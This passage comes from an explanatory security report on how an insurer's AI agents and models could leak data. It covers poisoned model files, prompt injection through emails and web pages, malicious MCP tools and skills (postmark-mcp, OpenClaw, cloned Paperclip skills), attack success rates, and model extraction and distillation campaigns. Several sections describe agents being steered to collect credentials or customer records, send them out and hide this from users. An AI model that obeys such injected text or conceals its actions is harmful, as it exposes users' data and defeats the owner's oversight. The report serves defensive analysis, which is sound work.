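In April 2025, Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, after checking 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Those models would be nearly 4% of the repositories, hundreds of times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found.

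The counts differ mostly because each group counted different things. A scanner may flag a file for containing a function that could do harm, even if its author used it innocently, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked for code that was actually malicious. The insurer can use Protect AI's figure to estimate how many models deserve a closer look, but the smaller counts are better evidence of how many were built to attack someone. All three surveys are more than a year old, and the number of models on Hugging Face has grown since.

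None of them measured thefts. A malicious model does no damage unless someone loads it, and some of the malicious models that researchers find are other researchers' tests or demonstrations. The harmful code often gives an attacker remote control, which could lead to data collection but doesn't itself collect data. The public evidence that thieves have taken data from machine learning teams is therefore much stronger for packages than for model files.

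### What safer formats and scanners miss

Hugging Face developed Safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A Safetensors file contains a short description of the weights, including their names and dimensions, followed by their values. The format has no place for instructions, so a program that reads the file has nothing to execute. In 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the format's software and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

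The Safetensors format protects only the file that uses it. A repository can combine Safetensors weights with custom Python code, which is as risky to run as any other program from a stranger. The format also doesn't show who made the weights or whether someone has altered them. Converting an old pickle file to Safetensors requires opening it first, which is safe only on an isolated machine or with a loader that doesn't run the instructions in the file.

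*PickleBall* (Kellas and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the older pickle format. PyTorch's restricted loader offers some protection by accepting only approved kinds of content, and it has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. But the study found that restricted loading failed for about 15% of the pickle models, and users who need one of those may turn the protection off. Version 2.6 also fixed a flaw in the loader that had let specially made files run code despite the restrictions.

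Scanners inspect a file without loading it and look for instructions associated with attacks. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results. This catches careless attackers and known methods, and it requires no effort from users. But a scanner can miss a harmful file if it doesn't recognise a harmful function or interprets the file differently from the program that will load it.

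In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained code for remote control. The site's scanner had not marked them as unsafe, and Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report. Researchers have since found more flaws in the same scanner, which its maintainers have fixed. When Kellas and colleagues tested scanners, the scanners missed some known malicious models and raised false alarms about harmless ones. Frequent false alarms also weaken security, because people learn to ignore them.

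For most users, a Safetensors file without custom code is safer than a pickle file that has passed a scan. But the insurer still needs Python packages to load a model in any format. On a machine with LiteLLM 1.107.0 installed, the malware would have run as soon as Python started, before the program opened the model file.

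## How can an AI agent's own tools be used to take data?

An AI agent may already have tools that can search for data and send it out, so an attacker who can influence the agent or one of its tools may not need to install anything else. Malware in a Python package, by contrast, has to do both itself.

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant has three tools: one to search claims files, one to read a shared mailbox and one to send email. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the details it needs, such as a recipient and a message. The agent's software puts this information into the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. The context also contains the company's rules, the employee's request and a record of what the agent has done so far.

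The model can open a mailbox only by writing a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. The software may refuse the request or ask a person to approve it. If the request goes ahead, the tool runs and its result is added to the model's context. The model reads the context again and either calls another tool or answers the employee. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) sets out this loop formally and treats everything that enters from outside, including tool results, as untrusted.

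The weakness is that the company's rules, the employee's request and the contents of a stranger's email all reach the model as text. The software usually labels each piece with its source, but the model still has to work out whether a sentence in an email is information or an instruction to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

### A leak without malware

Prompt injection exploits that mistake. NIST, which also calls it agent hijacking, lists emails, websites and code repositories among the places where an agent may encounter an attacker's text.

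At the insurer, someone could email the shared mailbox instructions for the assistant to look up other customers' claims and forward them. If the assistant complies, it collects the claims with the search tool and sends them out with the email tool. Both tools work as intended, and there is no malicious file for a scanner to find. The assistant meets all three conditions Databricks warned about, since it can see private data, reads outside material and can send messages.

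Researchers have shown that attackers can use an AI agent's own tools to take data from widely used products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists two examples. In 2024 the security company PromptArmor planted a message in a public Slack channel that made Slack's AI assistant leak data from a victim's private channels through a link. In 2025 Invariant Labs showed that a GitHub issue (a public bug report or request) containing malicious instructions could make a developer's assistant publish data from private repositories.

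In the Slack attack, the data left through a link, and in the GitHub attack, the assistant could write somewhere that outsiders could read. A company that checks only whether its agent can send email would miss both routes.

### When the tool itself is malicious

In other attacks the agent's tool is itself hostile. The malicious part can be in the tool's code, its description or its responses.

Malicious code in a tool performs an extra action whenever the agent calls the tool, and the model never sees that code. An attacker can also influence what the model does by writing a malicious tool description. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) explains that models use descriptions to help decide which tools to use and what to do, so whoever controls a description can influence how the agent uses its other tools too. In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a harmless-looking MCP server that later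 changed its tool description. The new description got the agent to send a user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool.

A malicious tool response resembles ordinary prompt injection, except that the tool's operator supplies the instructions. The company therefore has to remove the tool and find out what the agent did while the tool was connected. If a legitimate web-browsing tool returns a page containing malicious instructions, the company can avoid the page and keep the tool.

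In August 2026, Fogel's team at Pillar Security found an MCP server that manipulated agents through both its tool descriptions and its responses. Its stated purpose was to format and summarize text, and it did only that for the first three tool calls. It then changed its tool descriptions and the prompt templates it returned to include instructions for the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user.

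On 10 August, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to other people's projects within 74 minutes. Most of the changes would have connected those projects to the server. The researchers counted the proposals on GitHub and confirmed the server's behaviour by sending it harmless text. When they checked, none of the projects had merged the changes through GitHub's normal process, and Fogel reports no theft from this attempt.

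### The email tool that copied its messages

The package postmark-mcp, the poisoned email server that ATLAS records, reached users. Postmark publishes on GitHub the code of an official MCP server for its email service. Someone copied that code, added to it and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark says it was not involved and had never published its server on npm.

According to The Hacker News (2025), the package appeared on 15 September 2025 and turned malicious two days later with version 1.0.16. That version added a single line of code that made the package's author a hidden recipient of every message. Koi, the security company that found it, notes that these messages could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. Someone who reads a password reset may be able to get into another account, so the theft could extend beyond email.

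This attack did not require fooling a model. The agent called the tool to send a message, the tool reported success, and the extra recipient never appeared in anything the model wrote. The copies went out through the company's normal email service, so the traffic would have looked mostly normal at a firewall. Both Koi and Postmark advise users to check their email logs, where the hidden recipient should be visible.

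Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the author a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called this a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, which would include the clean versions. For Koi's estimate to be right, nearly one in five of all downloads would have to belong to a different organisation running the malicious version. The true number could be much lower, and neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim.

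Koi also writes of emails leaking "for months", which doesn't fit the dates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious version appeared. By then the package's author had deleted it from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but installed copies would have kept working until users removed them.

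### OpenClaw: four cases from researchers

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines and connect to their files, email and chat accounts. Users can extend it with skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular job. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a skill has the same authority as the agent itself. A malicious skill can therefore use any account the agent is logged in to.

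MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February 2026. It examined four cases that researchers had reported in the previous two weeks and matched each step to ATLAS.

- On 25 January a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications and give the agent orders through its chat window.
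- On 26 January researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill on OpenClaw's public skill registry that could run code on a user's computer.
- On 1 February a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over the agent and then the computer it ran on.
- On 3 February the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could inject instructions that stayed in the agent's future prompts, so that an attacker could continue to send it orders.

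All four show what attackers could do, but none is a confirmed criminal theft. The hundreds of control panels were exposed, which doesn't mean anyone took data from them. The poisoned skill had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but MITRE attributes this to flaws in the registry's interface that the researchers used to create a false sense of trust. The download count is better evidence of how easily someone can make a skill look popular than of how many people it could have harmed.

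MITRE identified seven new techniques and labelled most of the techniques in the investigation "Demonstrated". It also found a weakness in OpenClaw's memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks. OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users and skills in the same way, without recording how far to trust each source or when to discard the text. An injected instruction could therefore affect a task unrelated to the page it came from.

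Criminals were already publishing malicious skills. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of thousands of skills from several marketplaces, cites a campaign from the same month with more than 30 malicious skills for OpenClaw and Claude Code. The study itself found more skills that tried to steal credentials or other data. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious. That figure doesn't measure how many people installed one.

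### Cloned skills that later turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the largest reported campaign, in which an attacker impersonated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. On 2 July 2026 the attacker copied Paperclip's entire code repository, including its skills, under a very similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and were still identical to the originals.

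On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the skills, with instructions for the agent to download and run a program as if this were a normal part of installing Paperclip. The main skill files still described legitimate work, so someone who read only those would have found nothing wrong. The agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

The program was an infostealer. On a Mac or Linux computer, it searched 127 locations for login keys, cloud and database credentials, package registry tokens, and the settings of AI coding tools, then sent what it found to the attacker. It skipped files larger than about five megabytes, so it could not have taken a large model's weights directly.

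The attacker also published two infostealers on PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Defenders identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August while running a large batch of skills on test systems to see what they did. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and the code within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

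By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills, but Zenity warns that this isn't a count of people. Most users probably installed the skills as a set, with the registry counting each skill separately. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Several individual skills later showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so the 1.7 million total probably represents closer to 300,000 installations of the set.

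Even that figure overstates the number of thefts, because it includes installs from before 11 July and because the infostealer ran only if something triggered it, such as an agent following the setup guide. The infostealer collected credentials on Zenity's own test systems, but Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were.

Besides this attacker's skills, Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty names that someone had apparently reserved for future attacks, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

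### Building trust before the change

The people behind postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills each started with a real project's name and working code. This gave them a useful product with very little work, and a user who tested it would have found that it worked as described.

They then let the clean version build a record. Postmark-mcp had fifteen clean releases, which made it look well established, but it was only two days old when it changed. The Paperclip skills spent six days on the registry as harmless copies, and they kept their place and install count when their contents became malicious. That day, they were eighth on the registry's list of trending skills. A high position attracts more users, who may take the earlier installs as a sign that others have checked the skill.

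How a change reaches existing users depends on the type of tool. The malicious line in postmark-mcp came with an update, so someone who stayed on version 1.0.15 would have been safe. The server that Fogel studied runs on its operator's computer, so the operator can change its descriptions without the user installing an update. The Paperclip guide made the agent fetch a program from the attacker's server, where the attacker could replace it at any time. A user who reviews a remote tool on the day of installation therefore learns little about what it will do a month later.

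### How often does prompt injection work?

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban built LivePI to measure this under realistic conditions. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it working email and chat accounts, files with invented personal data and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They ran 169 attacks against each of five models from early 2026. The attacks arrived through group chats, emails, local documents, a public web page and links to code repositories.

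Each attack had one of five goals. Two of the goals, covering 68 of the 169 cases, were data theft. One was to find cryptocurrency wallet files and email the findings to an outsider, and the other was to send an outsider a summary of the user's inbox. The remaining three goals were to switch off security settings, run an untrusted program and transfer money. An attack counted as a success only if the attacker's text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the goal. Another AI model judged this from the record of each run, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails.

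| Model | All attacks (169) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Web page (50) | All except group chat (154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20% | 34% | 0% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 6% | 50% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 22.7% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. All 15 group chat attacks, six of them data thefts, worked on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this largely to OpenClaw, which gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as messages from the agent's owner, so the models had little way to tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.6 failed only three of the other 154 tests, so changing OpenClaw might protect an agent running on that model more than switching to a better model would.

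The study doesn't give separate success rates for data theft. It ran each case once, and only four cases used repository links, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The researchers also tested a filter and a check on each tool call. Together, these stopped every attack on GPT-5.3-Codex, but the researchers had designed the rules with these attacks in mind.

*IterInject* (2026) measures theft separately, in a simpler test with simulated tools. Software revised each attack based on the model's response. The agent completed the theft in about 23% of cases with a GLM model and 90% with a DeepSeek model. With a MiniMax model, the agent retrieved the private data in 75% of cases but sent it out in only 44.5%, so some models may resist exfiltration better than collection.

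Newer models seem to resist some of these attacks. In *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested instructions hidden in an agent's saved notes, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked no credentials in ten trials, while weaker models did worse. But ten trials is very few, since a model that leaks credentials 10% of the time would still leak nothing in ten trials about a third of the time. Opus 4.7 misused a tool in 90% of trials when the attack had a different goal.

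A low success rate gives a company limited protection, because attackers can easily try again. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack the agent without the user noticing. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 8,000 of these attacks succeeded, or about 3%, but every model failed at least once.

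### Have criminals used it to steal data?

At least one criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, has used prompt injection to take an AI vendor's keys. But most public examples of such thefts still come from researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke into AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

Other criminals have used the method for money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were also developing tools for injection attacks on agents.

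Public cases probably understate theft by prompt injection more than theft through malicious tools. Anyone can download a poisoned package or skill and examine it, which is how Koi and Zenity found the ones they reported. An injected email, however, may exist only in the victim's mailbox, and the agent that followed it leaves a record of what look like ordinary tool calls.

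## How is data extracted through a model's query interface?

Attackers can take data through a model's answers without breaking into the owner's network. They mainly use accounts and software that sends many questions and stores the replies. If the owner won't sell to them, they may buy access from a reseller.

Suppose the insurer let repair garages check a claim against its fraud model before submitting it. A dishonest garage might use this service to copy the model, which is called model extraction. The garage could then test false claims on its copy until one passed, and the insurer would see none of these attempts.

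Training data extraction instead tries to recover the text or records the model learned from, such as a customer's letter. A membership test only checks whether the training data included a record the attacker already has, but the result can still be harmful. If the insurer had trained its model only on claims it had investigated, a positive result for a person's record would reveal that the insurer had investigated that person.

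### What a copy contains

Call the target model f, a question x and the target's answer f(x). The attacker sends N questions and saves the pairs (x₁, f(x₁)) to (x_N, f(x_N)). They then train a new model, g, to make this average as small as possible:

(1/N) × [D(f(x₁), g(x₁)) + … + D(f(x_N), g(x_N))]

D measures how much two answers differ. If the service returns a fraud score, D can be the gap between the two scores. If it returns text, attackers usually train g to give a high probability to the words f generated, so D is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training g on f's outputs is called distillation.

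*Caliber* (2026), a paper on limiting extraction, defines the attacker's goal as the smallest expected difference between the copy's outputs and the original model's over all the inputs relevant to a task, including ones the attacker never sent. A low average difference on the collected questions is therefore not enough. If a garage had asked only about cars, its copy might work well for cars and badly for lorries.

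Extraction copies a model's behaviour, not normally its weights or training data, so the copy can have a different design and far fewer parameters. Someone who steals the weight files, by contrast, gets every ability the model has, including those they would not have thought to query. A copy made by extraction may also lack the original's refusals of dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives this as one reason to treat unauthorised distillation as a security problem as well as a commercial one.

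### Early experiments

Simple models are an exception, because an attacker can sometimes calculate their weights exactly. Logistic regression, a common method for detecting fraud, turns k inputs into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k + b

An attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the exact value of p gets one linear equation from each query. The unknowns are the k weights and the constant b, so k + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all, or 21 if the insurer's model had 20 inputs. If the model returned only "accept" or "review", the attack would be much slower, because each answer would reveal at most one bit.

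Tramèr and colleagues described the general problem in 2016 and copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). Later research turned to language models. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which the copy outperformed the original on some tests.

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial language models through the models' query interfaces. They obtained one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. A single layer is not enough to run a model, and nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a large language model from its answers.

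### How good are the copies now?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six extraction methods under matching conditions. The target was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the copy started from Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each method could send 1,000 queries. They measured the copy's accuracy on six standard tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense. They also measured how closely its answers to open-ended questions resembled the target's, on a scale from about 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. The table shows four of the six methods.

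| Method | How it uses the target's answers | Average accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains directly on them | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Keeps only the answer itself and drops the surrounding text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Adds follow-up questions and trains on the full replies | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| GAD | Trains the copy against a second model that tries to tell the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

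The copy made with Model Leeching solved almost as many problems as the one made with SeqKD, but its wording was much less like the target's. A fraud ring would care mainly about matching the target's decisions, while someone who wanted to pass off a copy as the original would also care about its wording.

The experiment is weaker evidence that 1,000 queries can transfer a large model's abilities, because the smaller model was already a capable assistant from the same family. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy barely changed, and the accuracy of two other methods fell. Most of the copy's accuracy therefore probably came from its earlier training. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

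Researchers often measure extraction by the number of queries it takes. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes an attacker by the number of queries they can send, the number of different prompts they have, and what the interface reveals. It treats filtering and training as free, although a real attacker has to pay for computing power. At an assumed price of one cent per query, 1,000 queries would cost $10 and 16 million would cost $160,000. Long programming tasks can cost far more than a cent each.

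### Recovering training data and testing for membership

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that recovered some of a model's fine-tuning data, the examples that adapt a general model to a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, then recovered 19.31% of the original instructions almost word for word, using an average of 1,000 responses for each topic they asked about.

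The attack also required 100 poisoned examples in the training data. A contributor to a shared dataset could add these, but an ordinary customer couldn't. The 19.31% is therefore a poor estimate of what the dishonest garage could learn, and it doesn't measure how much an attacker could extract from the far larger body of text that a model learns from before fine-tuning.

A typical membership test relies on models' tendency to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. Researchers rate a test by its advantage, the share of training records it correctly flags minus the share of other records it wrongly flags. If a test flags 60% of the training records and 50% of the others, its advantage is only 10 percentage points, and a positive result is weak evidence that a particular person's record was in the training data.

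*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) finds that a low advantage in membership tests doesn't prove that training data is safe, because the records most exposed to those tests aren't necessarily the ones a model will reproduce. It measures the risk of reproduction by the expected number of attempts needed. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of completing a customer's letter word for word, an attacker who knows the opening lines needs about 10,000 attempts on average. At a cent each, that costs $100. The attacker would still have to recognise the real letter among thousands of invented ones.

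### Distillation with thousands of accounts

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 were far larger than these experiments. Anthropic attributed them to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It reported a total of about 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 667 exchanges per account. Its separate figures for the three companies add up to at least 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account.

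The average combines companies with very different volumes. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic calls hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 per account.

All three companies targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as programming and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude write step-by-step reasoning for completed answers and grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

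Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other providers. It has the best view of the traffic, but it also has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China.

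Later figures are higher. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. By September, according to WDEZ, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May onwards to Alibaba. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic may have found more of the accounts after its first count.

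Anthropic also accused Chinese labs of sending their customers' prompts to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Anthropic says this exposed sensitive military and government data. The customers would have had no reason to think an American company was receiving their prompts.

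### The American advisory

The US government accused mostly Chinese groups of large-scale distillation in an April White House memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February report, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities.

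According to the agencies, the six companies reached American models directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route closed, software switched to another. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

At least one claim in the advisory can't be entirely accurate as written. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list of models could be right and the period wrong, since DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 after their first releases.

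### When is distillation theft?

Distillation isn't in itself illegal. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission, often through accounts opened under false pretences.

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, which isn't the same as stealing a trade secret. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open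 to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

China's Commerce Ministry has publicly rejected the accusations. In a response translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said the claims about Kimi K3 lack any actual evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation "a common practice" and accused the United States of double standards, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

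The ministry is right that the technique is widespread, but this doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts. Many Chinese models are also available with open weights, and a company that distils one of those under its licence hasn't evaded any access restriction. However, American companies have published little of the evidence that would let outsiders check who ran the accounts.

Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained. The advisory calls distillation the core of their development strategy, and one American official told Reuters it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

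Distillation probably can't replace the rest of training, because the volumes are too small. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 15 trillion that Moonshot reported for one stage of training Kimi K2.5. But the answers are more useful than their volume suggests, because developers use them late in training, when a small set of good examples can teach a specific skill. In a 2024 Chinese university project that Reuters examined, researchers turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

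### Query limits

Per-account query limits work best for a narrow service whose honest users need few answers. The insurer could allow each garage 20 checks a day with little inconvenience to most of them, although that many checks might still expose a small model within two days if it returned exact scores.

General AI services are much harder to protect this way. The 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign came from 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or only about 26 per account per day. Accounts that Anthropic banned early would have been active for less time, so the working accounts probably sent more. Even so, a limit strict enough to stop them could also stop an office worker who uses an assistant all day, and would stop a company that runs its customer service on the model.

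Per-account limits force a large campaign to use many accounts. At 26 exchanges a day, a single account would have needed about 3,000 years to do the same work. It is therefore better to control the supply of accounts than each account's allowance.

### Identity checks

Providers can make accounts harder to open by asking for proof of identity. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra work falls on students, independent researchers and new companies, who may have less paperwork than an established business. Anthropic doesn't report how many genuine applicants the checks have delayed or turned away.

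Identity checks also do little to prevent misuse of access that someone bought honestly and then shared or resold. A reseller's customers never deal with the provider, and a shared subscription may belong to a real person who passed every check. NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscription, or that reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. That could catch shared accounts, but it could also flag a company that starts at full volume because it moved a busy product from another AI provider.

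### Finding linked accounts

Single requests rarely look suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which thousands of honest customers might write. It became evidence of distillation when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats detection as monitoring a series of requests, in which weak signs can add up.

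Payment details and timing can show that accounts are linked. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers. Anthropic also identified MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Detecting linked accounts is therefore better supported by evidence than limiting queries, although Anthropic can't count the campaigns it missed.

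Some extraction traffic looks ordinary even in bulk. In tests by Liu and colleagues, two detectors recognised the follow-up questions that QEDKS generated, but they largely couldn't distinguish SeqKD's queries, which came from existing collections of questions, from normal use. *Caliber* likewise assumes that a provider can't reliably separate extraction from legitimate heavy use.

Detection mistakes can affect many people because most accounts are honest. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag nearly 100,000 honest accounts, about four times the number of fraudulent ones. For example, students working on the same assignment over a shared university network could look coordinated. A provider can reduce these errors by requiring several kinds of evidence, but it would then have to keep and compare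 more information about its customers. Sharing the results with other providers, as the agencies recommend, would help them detect fraud but would also pass on any mistakes.

### Worse answers for suspected accounts

The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, notes that providers would do this without telling the user, and only when they are highly confident that a request is malicious. Banned attackers know to open another account, but if they don't notice that the answers have been altered, they may waste time and money collecting them.

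An honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers, and wouldn't know there was anything to appeal. The benefit is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of altering answers, using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target. One method, ADS, weakened copies made with QEDKS but had little effect on those made with SeqKD. Another, Trace Rewriting, worked more consistently, but the copies it affected lost only a modest amount of accuracy.

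## How well do supply-chain controls keep these tools out?

Before a machine learning team can use a package, a maintainer approves the release, a build system turns the source code into a package, a registry distributes it, and the team's software picks a version and installs it. Every stage has controls, but each one checks something narrower than whether the package is safe. In the attacks of 2026, the controls on publishing often failed, but a short delay before installation would have kept out most of the malware.

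### The maintainer's account

PyPI has required a second login step from everyone who publishes packages since the beginning of 2024. Hardware keys protect against phishing much better than codes from a phone app. A fake website can trick a maintainer into typing in a code, which the attacker then uses on the real site, but a hardware key checks the site's address and won't respond to a fake. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant method. CISA's alert about the first Shai-Hulud worm recommended such methods for all developer accounts.

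A second login step checks that the person logging in has the right device, but not whether their computer has been compromised. Willison describes attackers who invite a maintainer to a video call, perhaps about a job, and persuade them to install a supposedly missing audio component. A stolen publishing token lets attackers skip the login altogether, which is how the malicious LiteLLM versions were published in March.

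### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing removes the need for a permanent token that a thief could find in a file. A project's maintainers tell the registry which code repository and automated workflow may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, it gets a credential that expires soon afterwards. More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and it accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded that year.

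In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this and other controls against past attacks. He reconstructed 12 incidents on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. If the projects had refused all token uploads, they would have blocked the 20 releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 published from a maintainer's hijacked account, because whoever controls the account can change its settings.

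Adopting trusted publishing also does little good while an old token still works. In 2024 attackers published four malicious versions of ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition models. They published the first two through the project's own workflow and the next two with a token that nobody had revoked. npm and crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, let projects disable publishing with tokens. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 18 of the 26 Rust packages with a trusted publisher had done so.

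LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack, according to PyPI's incident report. In October the attacker instead got LiteLLM's release pipeline to publish the malware.

### Signed build records

An attestation is a signed record of which repository and workflow produced a package. PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool create attestations by default, according to Sigstore, which provides the signing system.

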